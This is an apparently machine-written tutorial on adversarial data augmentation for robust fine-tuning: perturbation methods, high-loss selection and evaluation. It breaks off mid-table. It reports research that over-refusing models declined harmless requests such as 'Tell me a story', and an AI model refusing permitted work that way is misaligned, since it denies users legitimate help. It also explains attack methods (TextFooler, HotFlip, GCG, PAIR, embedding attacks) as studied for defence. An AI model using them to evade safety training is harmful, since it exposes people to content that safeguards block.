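# Adversarial data augmentation and high-loss sample selection for making fine-tuned language models robust

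## The problem and the basic training loop

Adversarial data augmentation trains a language model on versions of its training data altered in ways the model currently handles badly. Developers use it because a model that does well on ordinary text can fail when someone misspells a word, swaps in a synonym or adds irrelevant text. In one common version, the developer makes many altered copies, keeps those on which the model's error is largest, trains the model on them and repeats the cycle.

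A sentiment classifier can change its label when one word in a review is misspelled or replaced with a synonym. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the review as negative, with confidence that rounds to 100%. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, flipped a positive label on "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" by misspelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful". To illustrate both failures with one sentence, suppose that the BERT classifier also mislabels "Perfcet performance by the actor".

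Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on data for a particular task or behaviour. BERT, for example, first learned from a large body of general text and can then be fine-tuned on film reviews. Fine-tuning may update all of the model's weights, or only small added matrices, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Training lowers the loss, which is the training error on one example. For classification the formula is

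loss = −ln p(correct answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The original review has a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. The "Spotless" version leaves at most 0.5% for "positive", so its loss is at least 5.3. With two possible labels, the answer turns wrong when the loss passes 0.69, the point where p drops below one half. Loss can also register damage that accuracy misses. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test of six models on altered French text, Gemma-3-27B-it lost less accuracy under heavy keyboard typos than under light ones, yet its loss rose.

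Perturbed copies are training inputs altered in a way meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, "Perfect performance by the actor" might become "Spotless performance by the actor" or "Perfcet performance by the actor". Inputs can also be altered by padding. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) added ten nonsense tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of emails and tested whether a spam filter still classified them correctly.

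The definition includes the word "meant" because many copies do change the answer. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms. It had turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". The researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that such changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's copies averaged 3.28 and those of a rival attack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. With stricter checks on meaning and grammar, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Training on the loosely checked copies also lowered the model's accuracy, while training on the strictly checked ones did not.

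Wrong labels are a particular problem when selecting by loss. A review that has become negative but is still labeled "positive" will have a high loss on any good classifier, so it will rise to the top of the ranking. To guard against this, Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks so that the added text could not change the correct answer. For the other tasks, they checked a random sample of copies by hand.

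### Measuring the failure

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed inputs. To measure robustness, researchers run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that makes the model err. The attack success rate is the share of the model's initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example of a misspelling attack on an older type of neural network. The model correctly classified 157 of 200 film reviews, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5% (29 of 200). The success rate excludes the 43 reviews that the model misclassified before the attack. Howe and colleagues point out that including them would make it impossible to distinguish a lack of robustness from a lack of ability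 at the task.

The problem looks much more serious when someone searches for damaging edits than when the edits are random. Random typos now do fairly little harm to classification. Heavy keyboard typos, the most damaging change in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, lowered the six models' accuracy by between 0.89 and 4.02 percentage points. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), which covers several languages, finds more damage in reasoning than in simple classification. On school mathematics problems, the score of Alibaba's Qwen models fell from around 40 to around 27 at the highest typo rate.

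Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of which model will be robust. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models at recognising what a user wants, without fine-tuning them for the task. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy on the main dataset, but typos reduced its accuracy by nearly nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

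Typos can do more damage when they are chosen to change the model's answer. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted single-character edit to each review until one changed the answer of a fine-tuned BERT classifier, cutting its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the recent figures, but much of the gap probably comes from searching for harmful edits.

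### The loop

The training procedure has five steps:

1. Make perturbed copies of training inputs and give each copy the label of its original. All the copies available for training form the candidate pool.
2. Run the current model on the copies and compute the loss on each.
3. Select copies, wholly or mainly those with the highest loss.
4. Train the model on a mix of the selected copies and clean data.
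5. Go back to step 1 for new copies, or to step 2 to rescore the old ones.

One pass through these steps is a round. In the running example, "Spotless performance by the actor" enters the pool with the label "positive". Its loss is 5.3 or more, so it is selected, and the model trains on it along with the original review.

Step 4 includes clean data to protect clean accuracy. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say that clean accuracy usually falls because adversarial copies look very different from ordinary text.

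Researchers set the mix in different ways. Kamalloo, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2022), in *When Chosen Wisely, More Data Is What You Need*, keep every original x and add its k selected copies x′, with k usually 1 or 2. In the plainest version of their method, the loss for one original and its copies is

−ln p(y | x) + (1/k) Σ −ln p(y | x′)

where y is the correct answer and the sum runs over the selected copies. The original therefore has the same weight as its copies together. For the film review with "Spotless" as the only selected copy, the total is at least 0.01 + 5.3, so nearly all the pressure on the weights comes from the copy.

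Howe and colleagues instead fix the size of each round at 1,000 examples. In every round they attack part of the training data and add 200 of the attacked copies to a pool. The first round trains on 200 copies and 800 clean examples, and the second on 400 copies and 600 clean examples. From the fourth round on, the mix stays at 800 copies and 200 clean examples. Once the pool holds more than 800 copies, they have to choose which ones to train on. Some procedures drop the clean data after an initial phase. In the TextAttack software, Morris and colleagues replace the whole training set with a perturbed version, which they regenerate periodically.

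### Three uses of the loss

The loss enters this loop at three points, and descriptions of "loss-based" methods often blur them.

An attack searches for a perturbation by changing the text while the model's weights stay fixed. Howe and colleagues mainly use an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which computes how the loss responds to each added token, shortlists replacements and keeps the best one for its next step. Such an attack might arrive at "Spotless" after trying other words in the same position.

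To select between two finished copies, such as "Spotless performance by the actor" and "Perfcet performance by the actor", the developer runs the model on both, computes the loss for each, and keeps the copy with the higher loss. This selection changes neither the text nor the model's weights.

In the update, the text stays fixed and the weights change, so that the loss on the chosen copy goes down.

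A method can search for altered copies of training examples that damage the model's performance, rank copies by loss, or do both. TextAttack's training mode searches for damaging copies but does not rank them afterwards. Kamalloo and colleagues produce copies by general-purpose means, such as translating a sentence into German and back, and use the loss of the model being trained only to rank them. Howe and colleagues both search and rank. An improvement in robustness from training on copies found by search is therefore not enough to show that selecting by loss helps.

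Kamalloo and colleagues also allow copies to be ranked by how much the model's output on each copy differs from its output on the original, rather than from the correct label. The two rankings are nearly the same for a review that the model correctly labels positive with 99% confidence. They can be completely different when the model gets the original wrong, because a copy with the same wrong answer then counts as easy when it is compared with the original's output, but not when it is compared with the correct label.

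### Which copies compete, and when

Suppose the pool holds two copies of each of two reviews, with made-up losses. The copies of the first review are "Spotless" (5.3) and "Perfcet" (2.1), and the copies of the second are "beuatiful" (1.5) and "dwnbeat" (0.9). If we train on the highest-loss copy of each review, we use "Spotless" and "beuatiful". If we instead train on the two highest-loss copies in the whole pool, we use "Spotless" and "Perfcet", and no copy of the second review.

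Kamalloo and colleagues choose among the copies of each original, typically keeping one or two out of eight. Every original then keeps its share of the training round, even if all its copies are easy. Choosing across the whole pool avoids training on those easy copies, but risks filling the round with copies of a few odd or mislabelled originals.

Howe and colleagues rank all copies in the pool by loss and again by recency, average the two ranks, and draw copies at random with weights that double about every 140 places up the ranking. An old copy with a high loss can therefore be as likely to be drawn as a new copy with a moderate loss, and every copy keeps some chance.

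Scoring the pool once, before training, takes the least compute, but the scores go stale. After a round of training, "Spotless" might have a loss of 0.05 and still be selected, even though another copy is now the hard one. Rescoring during training, as Kamalloo and colleagues do, fixes this but requires running the model again on each copy, and it still can't reveal a weakness that no copy in the pool tests.

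Generating new adversarial copies each round takes much more computation when every copy needs a search. In TextAttack's worked example, a successful misspelling took an average of 32.7 queries to the model. The search also gets harder as the model improves. Howe and colleagues found that an attack of constant strength rarely succeeded in later rounds, so they raised the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 during training.

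### Fixed and regenerated tests

The same question of timing comes up in evaluation. Static evaluation uses perturbed inputs generated once, usually against another model, while targeted evaluation runs the attack again on the model being tested. Si and colleagues use these terms, as does *Robust Text Classification* (2023).

Si and colleagues showed how much the results can differ. They fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, attacked it with two synonym-swapping methods, PWWS and TextFooler, and kept the resulting inputs as a fixed test. Then they fine-tuned BERT again on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of examples. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

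| Data and attack | First model | New seed, fixed test | New seed, regenerated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, PWWS | 19.17 | 44.98 | 18.73 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 5.66 | 45.36 | 3.46 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 23.36 | 69.88 | 25.61 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 3.48 | 76.64 | 1.64 |

The second model had no defence. It seems to have gained between 26 and 73 points on the fixed test, but nearly all of the gain vanished when the attack ran again. Models trained on adversarial copies showed the same pattern, scoring well on the fixed test and poorly on the regenerated test.

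A definition from Pruthi and colleagues makes the reason clear. They count a model as robust on an input only if it answers correctly on every permitted perturbation of that input, so robustness is the average over inputs of

min 1[the model is correct on x′], over all permitted x′

where the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. A fixed test tries one x′ per input, and picks it for the harm it does to some other model. Retraining might cure the BERT classifier of its trouble with "Spotless" and leave it helpless against "Flawless". The fixed test would record a success, and a fresh search would probably find the new weak spot.

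Both tests can only overstate robustness in this strict sense, because a search that fails may have stopped too early. The regenerated test gives a closer estimate, but its result depends on the strength of the attack, so two models are comparable only if they faced the same attack with the same budget. Fixed tests remain useful where nobody is searching for weaknesses, as with users' ordinary typos. In that case, testing every model on the same inputs, made without reference to any of them, gives a fair comparison and takes little compute.

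## Ways of generating perturbed copies

Methods for making perturbed copies differ mainly in how much they use the model being trained. The simplest methods misspell or reword the training text with a general procedure that doesn't use the model, and the selection step later identifies which copies are hard. Search methods query the model many times and keep the edits that worsen its predictions, which takes by far the most compute of the three approaches. Other methods leave the text unchanged and alter the vectors that the model computes from it.

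### Copies that don't depend on the model

Adding character noise takes very little computation and requires only a sentence and a typo rate. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) lists four ways to alter the word "cheese". Swapping two letters gives "cehese", shuffling the middle gives "ceehse", shuffling the whole word gives "eseehc", and hitting a neighbouring key gives "cheeae". *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) alters 10% of the words in each text by deleting, swapping, inserting or substituting characters, which turns "food" into "fodo" and "worse" into "wrse". A human reader can usually recover the original word.

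*EDA* ("easy data augmentation"; Wei and Zou, 2019) changes whole words instead, applying one of four random edits to a sentence. The table gives the paper's examples for "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life."

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. |
| Insert a synonym of some word at a random place | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. |
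| Swap two words | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. |
| Delete words | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. |

The number of words changed is n = αl, where l is the length of the sentence and α is the fraction of its words to change. With α = 0.1, a twenty-word sentence gets two changes. Deletion instead removes each word with probability α. Wei and Zou recommend sixteen copies per original when there are 500 training examples, and four when there are 5,000 or more.

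Adding these copies raised average accuracy on five classification tasks by 3.0 percentage points with 500 training examples, but by only 0.8 points with the full datasets. The networks tested were older ones without pretraining, and Wei and Zou expected little benefit for BERT. Bayer and colleagues cite later work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that many augmentation methods bring no gain with large pretrained models because these models are already robust to the edits. Such models would have a low loss on most of the copies, so a developer who selects high-loss copies would discard most of them.

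Random edits can also reverse a text's label, for example by deleting "not" from "not a good film" or adding it to "a good film". *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) avoids this by inserting only punctuation marks, which keeps every word in its original order. Training on these copies gave higher accuracy than training on EDA's on all five datasets tested.

Back-translation translates a sentence into another language, such as French, and then back, which can change both wording and word order. "Perfect performance by the actor" might return as "The actor's performance is perfect". Each copy takes two runs of a translation model, and a developer can make several copies by using several languages. The method has no setting for how much a copy should differ from the original. Sometimes the sentence comes back unchanged, and sometimes the translation loses a detail.

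Mask-and-refill replaces words using a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to fill blanks in text. For example, the program hides "Perfect" in "Perfect performance by the actor", and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The program then picks one of the likely words. One run of the model yields many candidates, which usually fit the grammar but can change the meaning. "Great" and "terrible" both fit this blank, so a method that uses these probabilities also needs a check on meaning.

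An instruction-following model can rewrite the whole sentence. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), which compares augmentation methods, prompts the model to keep "the original meaning and emotional tone exactly" and to output only the paraphrase. To get several copies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) tried both asking for one paraphrase many times and asking for many paraphrases at once.

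Recent procedures also filter the copies they generate. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a detailed example, though it uses the procedure to reword survey questions, not to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol writes candidate paraphrases, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, turns each candidate and its original into vectors. The program drops any candidate whose cosine similarity to the original (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1) is below 0.80. Qwen3-8B then checks whether the question's answer options still make sense. The program keeps up to five paraphrases, and GPT-5.6-Sol supplies synonyms for further variants, which must meet the same similarity threshold. Too few paraphrases passed for four questions, so the researchers wrote the rest by hand.

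This method requires generating one text per copy and running the filter, which takes far more compute than EDA and usually less than a search. Because the copies don't depend on the model being trained, a developer can make them once and rescore them in every round. But nothing steers the rewriting towards wordings that the model gets wrong.

### Searching for text that fools the model

The TextAttack software by Morris and colleagues builds every attack from four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. TextFooler, the attack that produced "Spotless performance by the actor", is one such combination.

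1. The goal is any label other than the correct one, here "positive".
2. The constraints rule out bad edits. The new word must be close in meaning to the old one and be the same part of speech, and the new sentence must resemble the original when a separate model encodes both as vectors. Function words such as "by" and "the" are off limits.
3. The transformation proposes edits. TextFooler replaces a word with one of its neighbours in a set of word vectors that researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For "Perfect", the neighbours might include "Flawless", "Spotless" and "Ideal".
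4. The search decides which edits to try and in what order. TextFooler removes each word in turn and watches how far the model's confidence in "positive" drops. It starts with the word that matters most, presumably "Perfect", and tries the permitted replacements. If one of them changes the label, the search ends. Otherwise it keeps the most damaging replacement and moves to the next word.

The search returns a copy that the current model gets wrong, or nothing if it runs out of words. A developer can replace each part separately. Using character edits instead of synonym swaps turns this into a typo attack, and using a masked language model instead of word vectors gives something close to BAE and BERT-Attack, two attacks that find candidates by masking words and refilling them.

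The search takes most of the computation. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm under the same constraints. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered sentences and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. Against BERT on short film reviews, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of inputs with an average of 77 queries to the model, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% with 3,226. When the training set has thousands of examples, a gain of about four percentage points does not justify about forty times as many queries.

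The constraints also affect how many queries each copy takes. With the stricter version of TextFooler that the researchers tuned to human judgements, greedy search took 27 queries on average but succeeded on only 10.6% of the reviews. If those averages include failed attempts, one successful copy takes about 85 queries under the loose constraints and about 255 under the strict ones. From 9,595 training reviews, the loose attack produced 7,382 copies and the strict one 825. The threshold on word similarity was the main restriction. Removing it raised the strict attack's success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it by only one percentage point.

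### The gradient shortcut

An attacker who can see the model's weights needs far fewer runs. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of every possible swap at once from the gradient of the loss. A model represents each token as a vector, its embedding, and the gradient gives the direction in which a small movement of that vector would raise the loss fastest. For a swap at one position,

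estimated change in loss = (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that embeddings have two entries and the gradient at "Perfect" is (2, −1). The embeddings are (0.5, 0.8) for "Perfect", (0.9, 0.3) for "Spotless" and (0.6, 0.9) for "Flawless". Moving to "Spotless" changes the embedding by (0.4, −0.5), so the estimate is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Moving to "Flawless" changes it by (0.1, 0.1), so the estimate is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the attack tries "Spotless" because its estimate is higher.

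Ebrahimi and colleagues write the formula for one-hot vectors, which are lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the character in use. The estimate is then the gradient entry for the new character minus the entry for the old one. The two versions give the same estimate because an embedding is a one-hot vector multiplied by the model's embedding table.

HotFlip scores every swap at every position with one forward pass (running the model to get the loss) and one backward pass (computing the gradient). Exact scoring would need one forward pass per swap, or about 14,000 passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the b best partial results at each of r successive changes and needs about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. *White-to-Black* (2019), a paper on running such attacks with less computation,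 points out that HotFlip is still inefficient because it learns nothing from the examples it has already attacked.

The estimate assumes that the loss rises at a constant slope from the old token to the new one, but the slope can change between them. The loss on "Spotless", for example, is at least 5.3, while the estimated rise in the made-up calculation is 1.3. The ranking of candidates matters more than the size of the estimated rise, but it can also be wrong, so GCG, the attack Howe and colleagues use, computes the real loss of the candidates on its shortlist.

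HotFlip can change a classifier's prediction by altering a single character. In one example, a news classifier labeled an article about Soweto's "mood of optimism" as world news with 57% confidence. When HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labeled the article as science and technology with 95% confidence.

For training, Ebrahimi and colleagues simplified the attack further by computing one gradient per text and making all the most promising flips at once, up to 20% of the characters. They compared this with training on random character changes and with adding adversarial noise to the embeddings.

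| Training | Error on clean text | Success rate of HotFlip's beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise on the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip copies | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Random noise gave almost no protection, so the benefit came from choosing the flips with the model's gradient. The comparison favours HotFlip, though, since the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Even so, the attack succeeded against the HotFlip-trained model more than two times in three. The researchers attribute this to the test attack, which searches more thoroughly than the faster version that was practical for training.

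### Perturbing vectors instead of text

Searching over text is difficult in large part because text is discrete. For example, no word lies halfway between "Perfect" and "Spotless". Vectors are continuous, so an attack can follow the gradient in small steps instead of testing candidates one at a time.

*Virtual Data Augmentation* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) keeps its perturbations fairly close to real words. For each token, a masked language model estimates how likely every word in the vocabulary is as a substitute, with the original word left visible so that related words score higher. The method adds random noise to these probabilities and uses them as weights to blend the embeddings of all the words. The result for "Perfect" might be mostly "perfect" with some "great" and "flawless" mixed in. Training then penalises differences between the model's predictions on the blended input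 and the original. For BERT, this raised accuracy under attack from 32.7% to 45.0% on news articles and from 21.0% to 33.9% on short film reviews, with no loss of clean accuracy. On the long reviews in IMDB, accuracy under attack barely changed (31.0% before and 30.7% after).

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni et al., 2024) perturbs token embeddings without requiring the results to correspond to real words. The goal is a chat model that refuses harmful requests even when an attacker disguises them. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y ("Sorry, I can't do that.") and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack adds a small vector to the embedding of every token in the request and adjusts these vectors in ten gradient steps, each of which makes the harmful answer more likely. The length of the added vectors is limited to between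 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, so that the request doesn't turn into a different one.

With the perturbation δ fixed, the weights then change to lower

−ln p(y | x + δ) + ln p(ŷ | x + δ) − ln p(y′ | x′)

The first term makes the safe answer more likely, and the second makes the harmful one less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations (x′, y′), because without them it can learn to refuse everything. This method is called CAT. Its variant, CAPO, omits the ordinary conversations and instead compares the model's probabilities with those it had before training, which discourages them from changing too much.

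CAT and CAPO are about 120 times faster per example than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text suffixes found with GCG. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO need 10 forward and 10 backward. One update of the weights took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2, which processed 256 examples per update, and 3.2 seconds with CAT and CAPO, which processed 64.

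The training also protected models against attacks written in text, to differing degrees. The researchers tested each model on 40 harmful requests and counted how often an attack obtained a harmful answer. For Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5% with CAT and 20% with CAPO. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, fell from 90% to 77.5% with CAT and 7.5% with CAPO. When the researchers ran CAPO on Google's Gemma without the perturbations, robustness did not improve, so the gain there came from the perturbations rather than from additional training to refuse.

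CAPO made Mistral-7B more prone to over-refusal. The original model answered every request in a set of harmless ones phrased like the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story", but after CAPO it answered only about 64%. A related model trained with R2D2 answered 42.5%. That model refused "Tell me a story" but responded to "Could you please tell me a story?", and its responses to questions about bombs depended on phrasing in the same way. The training requests were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

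### Latent paraphrases

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, apply vector perturbations to ordinary rewording. They first tested Llama-2-13b-chat on 100 user requests, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people verified. When the model handled a paraphrase much worse than the original, its internal vectors for the two tended to be further apart, although the relation was loose (a rank correlation of 0.36).

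Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, therefore looks for a perturbation that is as large as possible. An inner loop adds a vector δ to the output of one of the model's layers and solves

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the vector, J(δ) is the loss on the correct answer with the perturbation in place, and J(0) is the loss without it. A penalty enforces the limit ε, growing whenever the perturbation changes the loss too much. An outer loop then holds δ fixed and trains the weights to lower J(δ).

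The limit on the loss is a proxy for checking that the meaning is unchanged, on the theory that a true paraphrase shouldn't make the correct answer much less likely. This is nearly the opposite of high-loss selection, and it seems to exclude some of the paraphrases the method should protect against, which keep the meaning but still cause the model to make errors.

Latent paraphrasing gives modest gains. Fu and Barez measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to one from GPT-4, using the paraphrase of each request on which the trained model does worst. This worst-case rate rose from 1.44% with ordinary fine-tuning to 1.99% with latent paraphrasing for Llama-3-8b, and from 0.01% to 1.59% for Mistral-7b. Adding paraphrases written by a language model to the training data did about as well, with 1.77% and 1.64%, though it gave a lower average over all paraphrases. Training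 the model to give consistent answers across paraphrases, another baseline, reached 3.09% on Llama-3-8b. A separate experiment in the same paper reports 4.98% for latent paraphrasing on that model, so the score varies between runs or settings by more than the reported gain.

Perturbing vectors is fast, but the copies are no longer text, so nobody can read one to check whether, for example, a positive review is still positive. Developers also can't look through the copies to see which wordings cause trouble, or reuse them on a model with different embeddings. Limits on the perturbation's length or on the loss control how far a copy may move, but people can't directly test whether those limits preserve the correct answer.

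### Whether copies keep their correct answer

Researchers can ask people to check perturbed text, and automatic checks are a poor replacement. Wei and Zou tested EDA by feeding copies to a classifier trained on the original data and plotting its internal vectors. They took it as a good sign that the copies landed near their originals. But if deleting "not" barely changes the classifier's vectors, the copy will land near its original even though its meaning has changed. Grammar checkers also miss errors. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found that an automatic checker flagged errors in 17.7% of adversarial texts, whereas people who saw each text beside its original reported new errors in 40.6%.

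Morris and colleagues, whose early human study produced the low ratings for preserved meaning described in the previous section, also asked people to tell real film reviews from altered ones. The judges were right 69.2% of the time on TextFooler's copies, where guessing would give 50%. The stricter version of the attack lowered this to 58.8% and raised the average rating for meaning to about 4 out of 5. However, BERT models trained on either set of copies were about as easy to attack as a model trained on the original reviews alone.

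A perturbed copy can change the meaning of the original without changing the correct answer, as when a positive film review describes the film differently but is still positive. Morris and colleagues imagine a case where the answer changes but the meaning doesn't, in which a classifier separates modern from early modern English and "why" is replaced with "wherefore". Training requires the original answer to still be correct for the copy, so in the most relevant studies people label the copies.

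Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-swapping attacks against sentiment classifiers and kept texts of up to 50 words on which an attack had succeeded. They then had 378 people label a selection of these texts along with unaltered reviews. People gave the expected label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the adversarial texts, so the edits account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the adversarial texts.

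The average hides a wide spread. In the following table, the attacks are grouped by where they get their replacement words.

| Source of replacement words | Share of texts that people labelled as expected |
|---|---|
| Masked language model | BAE 55.4%, CLARE 55.4%, BERT-Attack 71.1% |
| HowNet, a dictionary of word meanings | PSO 63.5% |
| WordNet, a thesaurus-like database | PWWS 74.8% |
| Word vectors adjusted for synonyms | FGA 84.2%, TextFooler 85.9%, Kuleshov 86.8%, IGA 87.5% |
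| None (original reviews) | 88.8% |

For two of the three mask-and-refill attacks, people gave the expected label only slightly more often than chance. Their results on the four attacks that use adjusted word vectors were statistically indistinguishable from those on the original texts, even though two of these attacks search greedily and two use evolutionary algorithms. The source of the candidate words therefore seems to matter more than the search method. The number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether people gave the expected label.

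These figures describe copies that had already fooled a classifier, which is the kind that high-loss selection would keep, wrong labels included.

The quality of the copies also depends on the task. TextFooler did well on sentiment, but in *AdvExpander* (2020), people correctly labelled only 71.5% of its copies when deciding whether two questions meant the same thing. The researchers blame poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". Such substitutions are less likely to change the correct label for a film review than for a pair of questions, where the label depends on exact meaning.

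Some studies report higher human accuracy on altered text. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) took replacement words from the same source as PWWS, and human judges classified 94% of altered IMDB reviews and 91% of altered sentence pairs correctly. IMDB reviews are long, which may explain part of the difference from the 74.8% in the table, since readers can rely on the rest of the review when one word is odd. Character edits are even less likely to change how people classify a text. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that HotFlip's flips lowered people's median accuracy on news articles from 87.49% to 85.71%.

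### Copies written by language models

Language models now write many of the copies, and recent checks suggest that the quality of the copies depends heavily on instructions and filtering. *Say It Another Way* (2025) had people assess 4,452 paraphrases by two language models. Both models could write good paraphrases, but quality varied among the five candidates for the same input, and the paper concluded that filtering was essential. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in several languages, native speakers judged only 90 pairs per language and accepted between 91.2% and 97.5% of the paraphrases, depending on the language.

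Persuasive rewriting is riskier because it can change whether a claim is true. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used a language model to restate true and false claims with 23 rhetorical techniques, and an annotator checked 30 claims per technique. The study kept the 15 techniques that preserved the original verdict in more than 80% of cases. Even with these, about one claim in ten wrongly became true, false or undecidable.

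A simple instruction had the largest effect in *Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering* (2026), a speech synthesis paper whose data are instructions for how a voice should sound. The researchers checked 800 rewritten instructions by hand. When the language model could rewrite freely, 40.4% of the rewrites had drifted from the original instruction. Constraints on the rewriting cut this to 15.4%, and an automatic filter then cut it to roughly 5%.

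The same paper measures how drift affects training. The full procedure, with about 5% drift, reached 56.4% accuracy at following instructions. Without the filter, drift was 15% and accuracy fell to 48.9%. The researchers describe a steady improvement as drift declines, but training on the freely rewritten data, with about 40% drift, gave 51.0%, which is better than the unfiltered version. The results with and without the filter are good evidence that filtering helps, but they don't establish that every reduction in drift does.

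All four checks examined copies straight from the language model or after a general filter, and none sampled the copies on which a particular classifier had the highest loss. If the whole pool has an error rate of 5% or 10%, the rate among the highest-loss copies could be much higher. A developer who selects by loss would learn more from checking a sample of the selected copies by hand than from the pool's acceptance rate.

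## The theoretical case for training on the highest-loss copies

Suppose a film review has four perturbed copies, on which the current model's losses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.3. The model gives the correct answer a probability of about 90% on the first copy and 10% on the last. Ordinary data augmentation trains on all four and tries to lower their average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ

where n is the number of copies and ℓᵢ is the loss on copy i. Here the average is 0.9. Every copy has the same weight in it, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from the first and gets the last badly wrong.

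Unequal weights might work better, but a developer has no direct way of finding the best ones. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) therefore train the model against the worst weights, those that maximize its expected loss. Their method, MMEL, is named after their paper, *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*.

### An opponent who sets the weights

MMEL treats training as a game. An opponent chooses weights w for the copies of each original so as to make the weighted loss high, and training changes the model to bring that loss down. With no restriction, the opponent would put all the weight on the hardest copy, so MMEL charges a penalty for straying from equal weights. For one original, the objective is

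min over models, max over w, of [ Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ − λ KL(w ‖ u) ]

where u stands for equal weights of 1/n and λ sets the size of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of weights is from another:

KL(w ‖ u) = Σ wᵢ ln(n wᵢ)

It is 0 when the weights are equal and reaches its maximum, ln n, when one copy has all the weight. For four copies the maximum is about 1.39.

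To find the opponent's best weights, hold the model fixed and consider moving a little weight from one copy to another. At the best weights no such move can raise the total, so extra weight must bring the same gain on every copy. The gain is the derivative of the bracket with respect to wᵢ:

ℓᵢ − λ(ln(n wᵢ) + 1)

Setting this equal for copies i and j and cancelling what they share gives

ℓᵢ − λ ln wᵢ = ℓⱼ − λ ln wⱼ, and so wᵢ / wⱼ = e^((ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)/λ)

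Since the weights must add up to 1,

wᵢ = e^(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ/λ)

This function is the softmax of the losses after each is divided by λ. At λ = 1 the four exponentials are 1.11, 1.35, 2.46 and 9.97, which add up to 14.89, so the highest-loss copy gets 9.97/14.89, or 0.67, of the weight. The table shows how the weights change with λ.

| λ | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 0.9 | Loss 2.3 | Weighted loss |
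|---|---|---|---|---|---|
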